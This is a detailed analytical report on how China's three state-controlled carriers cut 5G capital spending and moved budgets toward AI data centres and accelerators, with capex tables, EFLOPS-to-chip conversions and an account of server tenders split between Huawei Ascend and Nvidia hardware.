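# How China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom moved capital spending from 5G to AI computing

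## The carriers, the 5G build-out and national computing policy up to 2023

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run almost all of China's mobile and broadband networks. The Chinese state controls all three, and all three are listed on stock exchanges. From 2019 they spent heavily on 5G mobile networks. Since 2024 they have cut that spending and moved a growing part of their budgets into data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The reasons for the change were largely visible by the end of 2023 in the carriers' accounts and the government's plans for computing.

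### Who owns the carriers and who gets the cash

China Mobile is by far the largest of the three carriers. Its *2023 Annual Results* report revenue of 1,009.3 billion yuan, profit of 131.8 billion yuan and 991 million mobile customers. China Telecom had about half that revenue, 513.6 billion yuan, and 408 million mobile subscribers, according to its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*. China Unicom is the smallest, with 2023 revenue of roughly 370 billion yuan, estimated from the growth rates in Caixin Global's *China Unicom Slashes Spending, Pivots Harder to AI* (2026).

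A state-owned parent company held 72.72% of China Mobile in March 2021, according to the carrier's *Form 20-F* for 2020, an annual filing for American investors. China Mobile warned in the filing that the parent could nominate nearly the whole board and decide the timing and size of dividends, and that its interests might conflict with those of minority shareholders. China Mobile's shares now trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Its New York listing ended in May 2021 and trading in Shanghai began in January 2022, according to *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025), a summary of its annual report.

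Beijing also influences the carriers outside the boardroom. The industry ministry issues their licences and allocates radio spectrum. The government has also pushed prices down since 2015 under its "speed upgrade and tariff reduction" policy. In 2019 it told carriers to cut mobile data prices by at least 20%, and China Mobile cut them by 47%. China Mobile had also brought broadband to around 52,000 villages under a universal service programme, while warning investors that the state might not fully compensate it for such work. Managers also move between the carriers. Yang Jie, who became China Mobile's chairman in 2019, had previously chaired China Telecom.

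A carrier's budget has to fund state projects that may earn low returns and still leave enough cash for dividends. The state and the minority shareholders want much the same thing on dividends, since the state collects most of the payout. China Mobile paid out 60% of its profit for 2021, 67% for 2022 and 71% for 2023, and promised to go above 75% within three years. China Telecom raised its payout from 65% for 2022 to over 70% for 2023 and made the same promise. IEEE Techblog's *China's state owned telcos slash CAPEX to the lowest in decades!* (2025) lists government directives to raise market value and dividends among the causes of the carriers' later spending cuts.

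Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as base stations, buildings and servers. A carrier pays for these assets upfront but deducts their cost from profit gradually, as depreciation. If it buys servers for 10 billion yuan and expects them to last five years, it spends the full 10 billion in the first year, but its profit falls by only 2 billion a year. A longer assumed lifetime makes the annual charge smaller. In 2020 China Mobile raised its capex by 9%, yet its depreciation and amortisation charge fell by 10.4 billion yuan, mainly because it had adjusted the lifetime of its 4G equipment. That fall equalled about 9% of the year's operating profit.

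Dividend promises limit the cash available for capex. China Mobile had 123.5 billion yuan of free cash flow (cash left after capex) in 2023, comfortably more than the roughly 94 billion it needed to pay out 71% of its profit. China Telecom's free cash flow, by its own measure, was 13.0 billion yuan, but paying out over 70% of its profit required more than 21 billion. It could not keep raising both capex and dividends for long unless it earned more.

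### The 5G build-out and its peak

The three carriers' parent companies and China Broadcasting, a state cable and broadcasting company, received 5G licences on 6 June 2019. China Mobile began selling 5G service that November. Its total capital spending rose from 165.9 billion yuan in 2019 to 180.6 billion in 2020 and kept rising for two more years. TelecomLead's *China Mobile’s 5G Capex will be RMB110 billion in 2022* gives the 5G portion for 2020, and China Mobile's results give it for the later years.

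| China Mobile, billion yuan | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex | 180.6 | 183.6 | 185.2 | 180.3 |
| 5G capex | 102.5 | 114.0 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| 5G share of total | 57% | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| Everything else | 78.1 | 69.6 | 89.2 | 92.3 |

5G spending peaked in 2021, a year before total spending did. For 2022, China Mobile planned total capex of 185.2 billion yuan, including about 110 billion for 5G. Its *2022 Annual Results* show that it spent exactly the planned total, but only 96 billion of it on 5G. Some of the gap may be due to a change in definition, because the company used the term "5G-related" investment in its plan and reported investment in the "5G network" in its results. Still, money seems to have been moving out of 5G two years before the headline cuts.

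China Telecom and China Unicom spent less than China Mobile, partly because they built one 5G network between them. By the end of 2022 they shared more than a million 5G base stations. China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* puts the two companies' cumulative savings from sharing 4G and 5G construction at over 270 billion yuan. China Telecom's total capex was 92.5 billion yuan in 2022 and 98.8 billion in 2023. China Unicom's was 74.2 billion in 2022. IEEE Techblog reports that it fell 17% in 2024, which implies about 74 billion in 2023. The three carriers together spent a little over 350 billion yuan in each year.

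Spending could then fall because most of the network had been built. China Mobile's *2021 Annual Results* reports 730,000 5G base stations in use. Two years later the company had 1.94 million, with continuous coverage across nearly all counties and towns. Construction had apparently become cheaper too, since the company spent less on 5G in 2023 than in 2022 but added more stations, about 655,000 compared with 555,000. Customers had also moved to 5G, which had over 800 million connections in China at the end of 2023, 45% of the total, according to *Mobile Economy Report China 2024* (2024) from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. In March 2024 China Mobile announced that the investment peak had passed, as Yicai's *China Mobile to Cut 5G Spending by 20% as Payback Begins* (2024) reported.

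Yang Jie told reporters in 2025 that the next peak in network spending would come with 6G and start around 2028, while IEEE Techblog expects heavy 6G spending to start in 2030. Either way, the largest item in the carriers' budgets would shrink for several years.

### Slow phones, fast cloud

The carriers did not hand all of that money to shareholders, partly because 5G had done little to raise revenue. China Mobile spent 184 billion yuan on 5G in 2022 and 2023, and its average monthly revenue per mobile user rose from 48.8 to 49.3 yuan over those two years. Its consumer revenue grew by 1.4% in 2021, 1.1% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2023. *China telecom revenue growth slows as data use surges, earnings lag* (Zhou, 2026) cites ministry figures showing that mobile data revenue across the industry fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, so the first fall was in 2023.

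Cloud computing, the renting out of servers and storage over the network, looked very different:

| | 2022 revenue, billion yuan | 2023 revenue, billion yuan | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, consumer business | 488.8 | 490.2 | 0.3% |
| China Mobile, cloud | 50.3 | 83.3 | 65.6% |
| China Telecom, mobile services | 191.0 | 195.7 | 2.4% |
| China Telecom, cloud | 57.9 | 97.2 | 67.9% |

These cloud figures probably overstate the new business's growth. China Telecom's cloud revenue rose by 39.3 billion yuan in 2023, but its total service revenue rose by only 30.1 billion, even though its mobile and home broadband lines both grew. Either other revenue fell sharply or the company had begun to count older income as cloud. Similarly, China Mobile's cloud revenue grew by 33 billion yuan while revenue from its whole business-customer division grew by 24 billion. Even after a large allowance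 for relabelling, cloud was growing much faster than anything the carriers sold to phone users, and it needed data centres.

### Intelligent computing and the EFLOPS

Chinese planners and companies distinguish general computing, which runs on ordinary processors, from intelligent computing (智算), which runs on AI accelerators such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Huawei's Ascend series. These chips do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The carriers report their intelligent computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations a second.

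The figure comes from a multiplication:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed per chip

Dividing a reported capacity by the speed of one chip converts it to a number of chips. Makers quote speeds in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second, and one EFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS. The ratings below are for FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

| Chip | Peak FP16 speed, teraFLOPS | Chips for 1 EFLOPS |
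|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 989 | about 1,010 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 320 | about 3,100 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 6,800 |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to meet American limits on exports to China. The Ascend rating is the least certain of the three, because Huawei has made several versions of the 910B and reported figures range from about 280 to 400 teraFLOPS. China Mobile reported 10.1 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2023. That would take about 10,000 H100s or 32,000 Ascend 910Bs, and the mix of chips can't be determined from the EFLOPS figure alone.

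Precision is the easiest thing to get wrong when comparing computing capacity. Besides its 10.1 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, China Mobile reported 8 EFLOPS of general computing. According to a footnote, the industry measures general computing at FP32 (32 bits per number) and intelligent computing at FP16, so adding the two to get 18 would mix units. Nvidia also quotes a second FP16 speed for the H100, about twice as high, which applies only when a program can skip certain zeros in the data. A company that used that rating would report about twice the capacity for the same chips.

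Peak arithmetic speed also does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, which often limits how quickly a chatbot can write an answer word by word. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's rated speed but somewhat faster memory, so an EFLOPS of H20s can do far more of this work than an EFLOPS of H100s.

Training a large model requires a fast network, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually and sit idle when the network is slow. Some models can therefore be trained with ten EFLOPS in one hall but not, at least not efficiently, with the same capacity spread over a dozen cities. China Mobile planned to divide its capacity among national and regional centres and many small local sites. Customers who switch between Nvidia and Ascend chips may also have to rewrite and retune their code, because programs for Nvidia chips rely on a software layer called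 CUDA and programs for Ascend chips rely on one called CANN.

Carriers' capacity figures also do not measure how much computing customers use. If a carrier owns 1 EFLOPS, rents it out half the time, and its customers' programs reach 40% of peak speed, the useful output averages 0.2 EFLOPS. The carrier still reports 1 EFLOPS. China Telecom reported a utilisation rate of over 70% for its 513,000 data-centre racks in 2022, but the chips in a full rack can still be idle.

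### Beijing's plans for computing

National policy gave the carriers another reason to build and set out preferred locations. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, and three other central bodies approved the "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) programme, which named eight national computing hubs. Four serve the big centres of demand: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and electricity are cheaper. The plan was to move work that can tolerate a delay, such as backup or video rendering, to the west and keep services that need an instant reply near their users.

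For the carriers, this meant putting data centres in the hubs and laying enough fibre between them so that distance mattered less. China Mobile budgeted 48 billion yuan for its "computing force network" in 2022, about a quarter of its capex, which TelecomLead linked to the national strategy. When China Mobile described the same network a year earlier, it listed 407,000 racks for outside customers and 480,000 cloud servers, so the 48 billion yuan should not be read as an AI budget. China Telecom also said it was building around the eight hubs. By the end of 2023, China Mobile had data centres in all of them and had started work on a very large intelligent computing centre in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia.

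In December 2023 the planning commission, the new National Data Bureau and three other bodies issued opinions on turning these sites into one integrated national computing network. They set targets for the end of 2025. The hubs were to host at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity, and their new data centres were to get over 80% of their power from green sources. In demonstration areas, data was to travel within a city in 1 millisecond, within a region in 5 and between hubs in 20. The opinions also called for general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity to work as a common pool, which requires software that can send a job to whichever centre has spare capacity.

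The carriers had already started on much of this. China Mobile reported a network with the same 1, 5 and 20 millisecond tiers in its results for 2023, along with a trial of a network-wide scheduling system. China Telecom had a platform called XiRang that connected computing from different suppliers and let them trade it. Another aim in the opinions, a large cut in the cost of sending data between hubs, was awkward for the carriers' accounts because they own most of those lines. The state was asking them to build more capacity and charge less for it, much as it had done with mobile data.

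## What the annual results show, March 2024 to March 2026

Each March the three carriers report their results for the previous year and announce a capex plan for the current one. Their combined capex fell by about a tenth in 2024 and again in 2025, and in March 2026 they planned another cut of about 9%. Computing's share grew, but it is harder to establish how fast, because China Mobile, and possibly China Telecom, changed what they count as computing.

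### Smaller totals every year

The 2025 totals below come from China Mobile's *2025 Annual Results*, China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and a release by China Unicom (2026). IEEE Techblog gives the plans for 2025 and the 2024 totals of the two smaller carriers.

| Total capex, billion yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 plan | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
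| China Mobile | 180.3 | 164.0 | 151.2 | 150.9 | 136.6 |
| China Telecom | 98.8 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| China Unicom | about 74 | 61.4 | 55.0 | 54.2 | about 50 |
| Together | about 353 | 318.9 | 289.8 | 285.5 | about 260 |

The carriers plan to spend about a quarter less in 2026 than they did in 2023. They have also tended to spend less than they announce. China Mobile planned 173 billion yuan for 2024, according to a note by the broker 中信建投 (2025), and spent 164 billion. In 2025 the three together spent 1.5% less than planned.

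China Mobile's capital spending fell mainly because it spent less on 5G. *推理算力不设上限，派息率稳步提升彰显高安全边际* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a note for another Chinese broker, puts the company's 5G budget for 2025 at 58.2 billion yuan, 15.7% less than the year before. That implies about 69 billion in 2024, down from 88 billion in 2023. This drop of 19 billion was larger than the drop in the company's whole budget. China Mobile kept building 5G base stations, but more slowly, adding 467,000 in 2024 and roughly 370,000 in 2025.

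Yang Jie, then China Mobile's chairman, expected computing and AI to take a growing share of investment until the 6G build-out. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, also expected total spending to keep falling until the next large network.

Falling cash flow was another reason for restraint. China Mobile's operations generated 232.9 billion yuan of cash in 2025, down from 315.7 billion in 2024. Its free cash flow nearly halved to 82.0 billion, even though it cut capex by 13 billion. That was less than its dividends for the year, which came to 103.5 billion. It could cover the difference from its 232.8 billion of cash and deposits, but not indefinitely. China Telecom's operating cash flow fell by 13.8%. The company blamed this mainly on its "industrial digitalisation" business, which sells cloud and digital services to companies and governments and takes a relatively long time to collect payment.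 Computing is largely that kind of business, so a carrier that moves into it from phone subscriptions may wait longer to recover its investment, even if the investment is profitable.

China Mobile's reported profits looked healthier than its cash, partly because of accounting. In its mainland accounts for 2024, operating profit rose by 8.2 billion yuan, while depreciation and amortisation fell by 16.6 billion. China Mobile attributed the lower charge mainly to longer assumed lifetimes for 5G radio and related transmission equipment. Without that change, operating profit would probably have fallen.

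### What computing received

In March 2025 China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing, almost exactly what it had spent in 2024. The company was promoting AI but already had spare chips. Its GPU utilisation had been only 20%, according to Zhang and colleagues. It rose to 68% after the company adapted its systems to run the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose R1 model drew very heavy demand in early 2025. The share of computing resources that China Mobile had sold rose by more than 40 percentage points, to 77%. The company also set no upper limit on investment in inference (running trained models to answer users' requests), so the 37.3 billion was less firm than the other lines in the budget.

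By March 2026 all three carriers planned to spend more on computing. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2025* gives only its total planned capital spending for 2026, 136.6 billion yuan. *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, 2026) reports that this included 37.8 billion for computing, up 62.4%, 8.9 billion for what China Mobile calls its AI network, up 19.8%, and 79.2 billion for the communications network, down 20.3%. At China Telecom, the network's share of the budget was to fall from 51% to 41% and computing's share was to rise from 25% to 35%, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). China Unicom promised over 35% of its budget for computing but did not disclose the equivalent share for 2025.

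Those percentages make it possible to work out most of the amounts in yuan.

| Billion yuan | Network, 2025 | Network, 2026 plan | Computing, 2025 | Computing, 2026 plan | Computing as share of 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 99.4 | 79.2 | 23.3 | 37.8 | 28% |
| China Telecom | about 41 | about 30 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 35% |
| China Unicom | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | over 17.5 | over 35% |
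| Together | | | | about 81 | about 31% |

Computing was still under a third of the three companies' combined planned spending. China Mobile lowered the average because it accounted for more than half of the combined budget and planned the smallest share for computing. Counting China Mobile's AI network as computing would raise the combined share to about 35%.

China Mobile and China Telecom together planned to cut network spending by about 31 billion yuan and raise computing spending by about 20 billion, so not all the money taken from networks would go to computing. The 81 billion yuan of computing capex can also pay for buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud servers, not only AI chips.

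Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives a higher figure for China Mobile, with AI and computing at "over 37%" of network investment. The computing and AI networks account for 46.7 billion yuan, which is 37.1% of the 125.9 billion yuan for those two networks and the communications network combined. The percentage therefore appears to combine computing with AI and exclude the 10.7 billion yuan of the budget outside the three networks. China Mobile's 28% is the closest equivalent to China Telecom's 35%.

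The commercial case for the shift was mixed. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Tomás (2026), in *China Unicom cuts capex, boosts AI infra spending*, that high growth in cloud and AI services justified China Unicom's investment as consumer revenue slowed. AI revenue grew by 147% at China Unicom, and revenue from intelligent computing services grew by 279% at China Mobile. Growth slowed in the much larger cloud businesses, though. China Unicom's cloud revenue grew by 5.2% in 2025. China Telecom's surged in 2023, then grew by 17.1% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025. China Telecom's revenue from AI and intelligent computing was 12.3 billion yuan, or 2.5% of service revenue. AASTOCKS's *CHINA TELECOM Guides 9.2% Drop in Capex This Yr* reports Ke's view that AI data centres will be the main source of future revenue and profit, but in early 2026 the carriers were spending before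 that forecast had come true.

### Changed categories

If China Mobile's 37.8 billion yuan is 62.4% more than it spent on computing in 2025, it spent about 23.3 billion that year. In March 2025 it had planned to spend 37.3 billion. Either it underspent by about 14 billion, more than a third of the plan, or it moved some spending out of the computing category.

The table compares the 2025 plan with the 2025 amounts implied a year later. 中信建投 uses the older label "connectivity", which includes 5G.

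| China Mobile, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025, planned in March 2025 | 2025, implied in March 2026 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, later communications | 87.2 | 71.6 | 99.4 | 79.2 |
| Computing | 37.1 | 37.3 | 23.3 | 37.8 |
| AI network | – | – | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Everything else | 39.7 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 10.7 |
| Total | 164.0 | 151.2 | 150.9 | 136.6 |

China Mobile's total spending was within 0.3 billion yuan of the plan. If the computing gap were a real underspend, the company would have had to spend the money elsewhere, and the only line that grew much was communications. It is hard to believe that China Mobile overspent there by 27.8 billion yuan, or 39%, in a year when it built fewer 5G stations than in 2024.

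China Mobile also reorganised its revenue into communications, computing and AI services, and its capex plan for 2026 uses the same three categories. Its cloud revenue for 2024 was 100.4 billion yuan under the old categories. In the 2025 results, revenue from the new "computing services" category was only 89.8 billion yuan, after growth of 11.1%, even though the category includes cloud applications and data centres as well as cloud computing. The company must have moved much of what it used to call cloud revenue into other categories.

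Most of the 14 billion yuan gap therefore probably comes from redrawn categories. China Mobile may also have underspent, particularly as it rents computing capacity, which can reduce the need to buy it. The 62.4% increase may well be accurate for the new, apparently narrower category. But the plans for 2025 (37.3 billion yuan) and 2026 (37.8 billion yuan) don't show that computing spending was flat, because they probably cover different categories, and the 2025 plan is not a reliable figure for what China Mobile spent that year.

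China Telecom's figures have a similar break. IEEE Techblog reported that the company planned to raise cloud and data-centre investment by 22% in 2025, to 45.5 billion yuan, or 38% of the total. But 45.5 billion would be 54% of the planned 83.6 billion. If the percentage is right, the plan was about 31.8 billion. A year later the company reported that computing had made up 25% of its spending, about 20.1 billion. Its total was only 3.2 billion under plan, so if computing had fallen nearly 12 billion short, the company would have had to overspend heavily on something else. "Cloud and data centres" was probably a broader category than "computing". For both companies, the safest comparison is between the 2025 and 2026 figures in the March 2026 plans.

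### Owned, rented and connected capacity

The capacity figures rose much faster than the budgets. They also became less comparable.

| Intelligent computing, EFLOPS | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | What the 2025 figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 29.2 | 92.5 | Self-built and rented, at FP16 |
| China Telecom, owned | about 35 | 46 | Self-owned, precision unstated |
| China Telecom, wider total | – | 91 | "Self-owned and accessed", precision unstated |
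| China Unicom | over 17 | 45 | Ownership and precision unstated |

China Mobile reported 92.5 EFLOPS of computing capacity, about three times the 29.2 EFLOPS it had published a year earlier. According to a footnote in its results, the newer figure includes rented capacity. The company had not mentioned renting when it published the earlier figure, and it left the 2024 entry blank in its latest annual report, which suggests that the two figures measure different things. Some of the growth was surely real, given the rise in revenue from intelligent computing, but a carrier can also earn that revenue by renting chips and reselling time on them.

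China Telecom owned 46 EFLOPS of computing capacity, which Caixin reports was 30% more than a year earlier. Its wider figure of 91 EFLOPS also includes capacity that it "accessed", presumably other companies' machines connected to its platform. Ning describes the 91 as total computing capacity, which could include general computing, but China Telecom's announcement describes it as intelligent computing. Neither figure can be fairly compared with China Mobile's 92.5 EFLOPS, which includes rented machines but, judging by its footnote, not machines that are merely connected. China Mobile appears level with China Telecom if the 91 is used, and twice as large if the 46 is used.

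Adding the carriers' totals could also count the same chips twice, if a private data centre rents them to one carrier and connects them to another's platform.

The capex figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing capacity China Mobile might own. China Telecom added about 10.6 EFLOPS of its own in 2025 and spent about 20.1 billion yuan on computing, or 1.9 billion per EFLOPS. China Mobile's total grew by 63.3 EFLOPS to 92.5. If it spent the full 37.3 billion yuan in its original plan, that would be only 0.6 billion per EFLOPS, and the restated 23.3 billion would be under 0.4 billion. China Mobile may get better prices, but they are unlikely to be three to five times better. At China Telecom's rate, its spending would have bought 12 to 20 EFLOPS. With the earlier 29.2, it would own between 41 and 49 EFLOPS, close to China Telecom's 46. The estimate is crude because computing capex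 also pays for things other than AI chips, and equipment bought in one year may start work in the next. Still, it suggests that China Mobile rents a large part of the 92.5.

China Unicom's figure may also include capacity that it doesn't own. Its capacity grew by up to 28 EFLOPS in 2025. If computing had already taken 35% of its capex that year, each added EFLOPS would have cost about 0.7 billion yuan, far less than at China Telecom.

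Data-centre power is probably a better measure than EFLOPS for comparing the carriers' physical size. China Mobile had 1.504 million standard racks for outside customers and China Unicom had more than 1.10 million. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, that is about 3.8 and 2.8 gigawatts. China Telecom reported more than 3.2 gigawatts of rack capacity. By this measure China Mobile is about a third larger than China Unicom, while its EFLOPS figure is double China Unicom's. The racks also hold ordinary servers and customers' own machines, so their capacity is a better guide to who has the space and electricity for AI than to who has the chips.

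The totals for the end of 2025 convert to these numbers of chips:

| End of 2025 | EFLOPS | If all Nvidia H100 | If all Ascend 910B | If all Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 94,000 | 289,000 | 625,000 |
| China Telecom, owned | 46 | 47,000 | 144,000 | 311,000 |
| China Telecom, wider total | 91 | 92,000 | 284,000 | 615,000 |
| China Unicom | 45 | 46,000 | 141,000 | 304,000 |

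The highest estimate for each carrier is nearly seven times the lowest. Uncertainty about the Ascend 910B's speed alone could put China Mobile's count anywhere from about 231,000 to 330,000 chips. The estimates for China Telecom and China Unicom also assume that they measured capacity at FP16, as China Mobile did. Many accelerators run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if either company used 8-bit ratings, it would need about half as many chips. The carriers' purchases are a better guide to which chips they use.

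## AI server tenders and the choice between Huawei and Nvidia chips, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, more than half of the servers in a large China Telecom order had specifications that pointed to Nvidia chips. By 2026, China Mobile's large AI orders were going to suppliers of Chinese systems. The tender documents show this change only indirectly, because most don't name the chip.

### How a tender works

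A carrier's headquarters buys AI servers for the whole group through a centralised tender (集采). It divides the purchase into lots and usually shares each lot among several bidders. *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (九九, 2026) gives the rules for a China Mobile purchase of 3,840 accelerators in two lots. China Mobile set a maximum price and rejected any bid above it. The top-ranked bidder would supply 1,920 accelerators in the larger lot and 768 in the smaller, and the runner-up would supply 768 and 384. A sole winner would supply the whole lot.

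A company's bid can be worth far more than what it ends up selling. Digital China, a technology distributor, announced a bid of 11.67 billion yuan in a later China Mobile tender, according to TMTPost's *神州数码：控股子公司中标中国移动新一代人工智能超节点设备集中采购项目* (2026). Its subsidiary won 2,048 of the 20,480 accelerators, so its share was worth about 1.17 billion yuan.

An award also does not commit the operator to buy the full amount. In 2024 the same subsidiary signed a framework contract to supply China Mobile with 842 servers over about a year, but the final number depended on actual orders, according to Digital China's notice (2024). China Mobile awarded contracts for 19.1 billion yuan of AI servers that year, while its chief executive, He Biao, put its 2024 AI investment at just over 10 billion yuan. Deliveries therefore probably ran well into 2025.

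Server makers win the tenders because the carriers order complete machines, with ordinary processors, accelerators, memory and cooling. Chip designers sell to the server makers. Reuters' *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders* reported that Kunlunxin, a chip company that Baidu controls, won over 1 billion yuan of orders for China Mobile projects. Its direct customers were the equipment makers ZTE and H3C.

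### Identifying the chip

A tender lot that requires CANN is for Huawei's Ascend chips. A lot labelled "CUDA ecosystem" may contain no Nvidia chips, because Kunlunxin's chips are also compatible with CUDA.

The host processor, which runs the server and feeds work to the accelerators, is another clue to which accelerators a server uses. Huawei commonly pairs its Kunpeng host processor with its Ascend accelerators. Digital China's server subsidiary, 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai), describes the machines it supplied for China Telecom's Kunpeng lots as "Kunpeng plus Ascend". An Intel host can work with many kinds of accelerator, so it is weak evidence without a speed requirement or a model name.

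When a tender notice gives no indication of the chip, the winners' names are the best remaining evidence. Kunlun Technology (unrelated to Kunlunxin), Huakun Zhenyu and Yangtze Computing are Huawei partners that sell Ascend servers, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). An order that goes entirely to such companies is probably for Ascend, though it isn't possible to tell the version from the names.

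### The main tenders

| Tender and date of result | Quantity | Value, billion yuan | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, October 2023 | 4,175 servers | about 8.4 | 53% of servers Nvidia H800, 47% Ascend |
| China Mobile, early 2024 | 1,250 servers | 2.5 | Unnamed, probably Ascend |
| China Unicom, April 2024 | 2,503 servers | about 2.0 | Unnamed, probably Ascend |
| China Mobile, May 2024 | 7,994 servers | 19.1 | Unnamed, probably Ascend |
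| China Mobile, inference, 2025 | – | about 5.1 | Two-thirds CANN, one-third CUDA-compatible, by value |
| China Mobile, supernodes, April 2026 | 6,208 accelerators | 2.1 | Ascend |
| China Mobile, supernodes, August 2026 | 3,840 accelerators | 1.3 | Ascend |
| China Mobile, supernodes, October 2026 | 20,480 accelerators | 11.7 | Unnamed, domestic, probably Ascend |

China Telecom's purchase is the best documented. *联通开展 AI 服务器采购，运营商加大算力投资* (马 and 袁, 2024) lists its lots, bids and minimum speeds. Two lots had Intel hosts and at least eight accelerators per server, each with an FP16 speed of at least 300 teraFLOPS. The paper labels both "H800", the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The lots also included 1,182 switches for InfiniBand, a networking technology that Nvidia dominates. The other two had Kunpeng hosts and a minimum of 280 teraFLOPS per accelerator.

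The figures below assume eight accelerators per server and a rated speed of 989 teraFLOPS for the H800, the same as the H100. For the Ascend chips, they use the required minimum speed.

| China Telecom, 2023–24 tender | Intel lots | Kunpeng lots |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2,198 | 1,977 |
| Accelerators | 17,584 | 15,816 |
| Bids, billion yuan | about 5.6, with switches | about 2.8 |
| Price per server, million yuan | about 2.6 | about 1.4 |
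| EFLOPS | 17.4 | 4.4 |
| Price per EFLOPS, billion yuan | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The Kunpeng lots contain 1,977 servers with eight accelerators each, or 15,816 accelerators in total. At 280 teraFLOPS each, the accelerators supply 4.4 EFLOPS. The Kunpeng servers were much cheaper than the others but cost about twice as much per unit of rated speed. Chinese chips made up 47% of the accelerators but only about a fifth of the capacity. Even the Kunpeng price of 0.63 billion yuan per EFLOPS is a third of the 1.9 billion that China Telecom's computing budget implied for 2025, presumably because that budget covered more than AI servers.

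The calculation assumes that the H800s arrived. If the Intel lots had only met their minimum speed, they would have supplied 5.3 EFLOPS and the whole tender 9.7. *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛* (杨, 2024) reports that China Telecom planned to add at least 10 EFLOPS in 2024, which is close to that lower total. It added about 24, closer to the 21.8 that a full delivery of H800s would give, but it may have obtained other chips as well.

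China Mobile bought 1,204 AI servers in September 2023 and put out a tender for another 1,250 in January 2024. Kunlun Technology and Huakun Zhenyu won 71% of the January tender, and FiberHome and Digital China won the rest. All four had also bid for China Telecom's Kunpeng lots.

The order for 7,994 servers was far larger. *中移动公布 191亿 AI服务器大单，高度重视 AI算力投资机会* (陈 and 刘, 2024) reports that seven companies shared it, led by Kunlun Technology with 21%, Huakun Zhenyu with 18% and Powerleader with 16%. Each server cost about 2.4 million yuan before tax, including accessories. None of the big sellers of Intel-based servers, such as Inspur, won a share.

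Kunlun Technology, Powerleader, Hongxin Software and Yangtze Computing won China Unicom's first headquarters tender for AI servers. The average winning bid was 2.05 billion yuan, or 0.8 million yuan per server, a third of China Mobile's price. Ma and Yuan had expected the tender to total about 4 billion yuan. China Unicom may have bought simpler machines, or the average bid may cover only part of the order.

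In 2025 China Mobile bought inference servers through a tender. Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025) puts the four CUDA lots at just over 1.7 billion yuan and the two CANN lots at about 3.4 billion. ZTE, H3C and Inspur won the CUDA lots, and Huawei's partners won the CANN lots. Kunlunxin's orders from ZTE and H3C, worth over 1 billion yuan, seem to belong to this tender. If so, Chinese chips accounted for most of the CUDA lots too, and Nvidia's share of the tender was small or nil.

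### Supernodes and ordinary servers

In 2026 China Mobile turned to supernodes (超节点), groups of accelerators linked by connections so fast that they work almost as one machine. Nearly every major computer vendor, including Huawei with its Atlas 950, showed one at a Shanghai AI conference that July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) identifies China Mobile's April and August purchases as Huawei Ascend systems for Hohhot. They cost about 330,000 yuan per accelerator. Yangtze Computing won half of the August order, and its share was worth 621 million yuan before tax. 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目* gives the value as over 700 million yuan, which matches if it includes 13% value-added tax.

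The October purchase was more than five times as large as August's and cost about 570,000 yuan per accelerator. China Mobile was buying "new-generation" supernodes, and the order included 448 switches and 82 storage systems, so chip prices alone don't explain the increase. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) describes all five winners as suppliers of domestic computing systems. Huakun Zhenyu won 30%, Powerleader 25%, a subsidiary of the camera maker Dahua 20%, Baixin 15% and Shenzhou Kuntai 10%. Dahua had to treat its award as a related-party transaction because China Mobile owns more than 5% of its shares.

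Other tenders of similar size were for general-purpose servers rather than AI accelerators. In June 2026 China Telecom awarded contracts for 40,000 servers under a price ceiling of 11.55 billion yuan, or about 290,000 yuan each. The Next Web's *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026) reports that 28,000 of them use Huawei's Kunpeng platform, although Huawei itself did not bid. In 2025 China Unicom budgeted 7.96 billion yuan for 87,000 servers, over 90% of them domestic.

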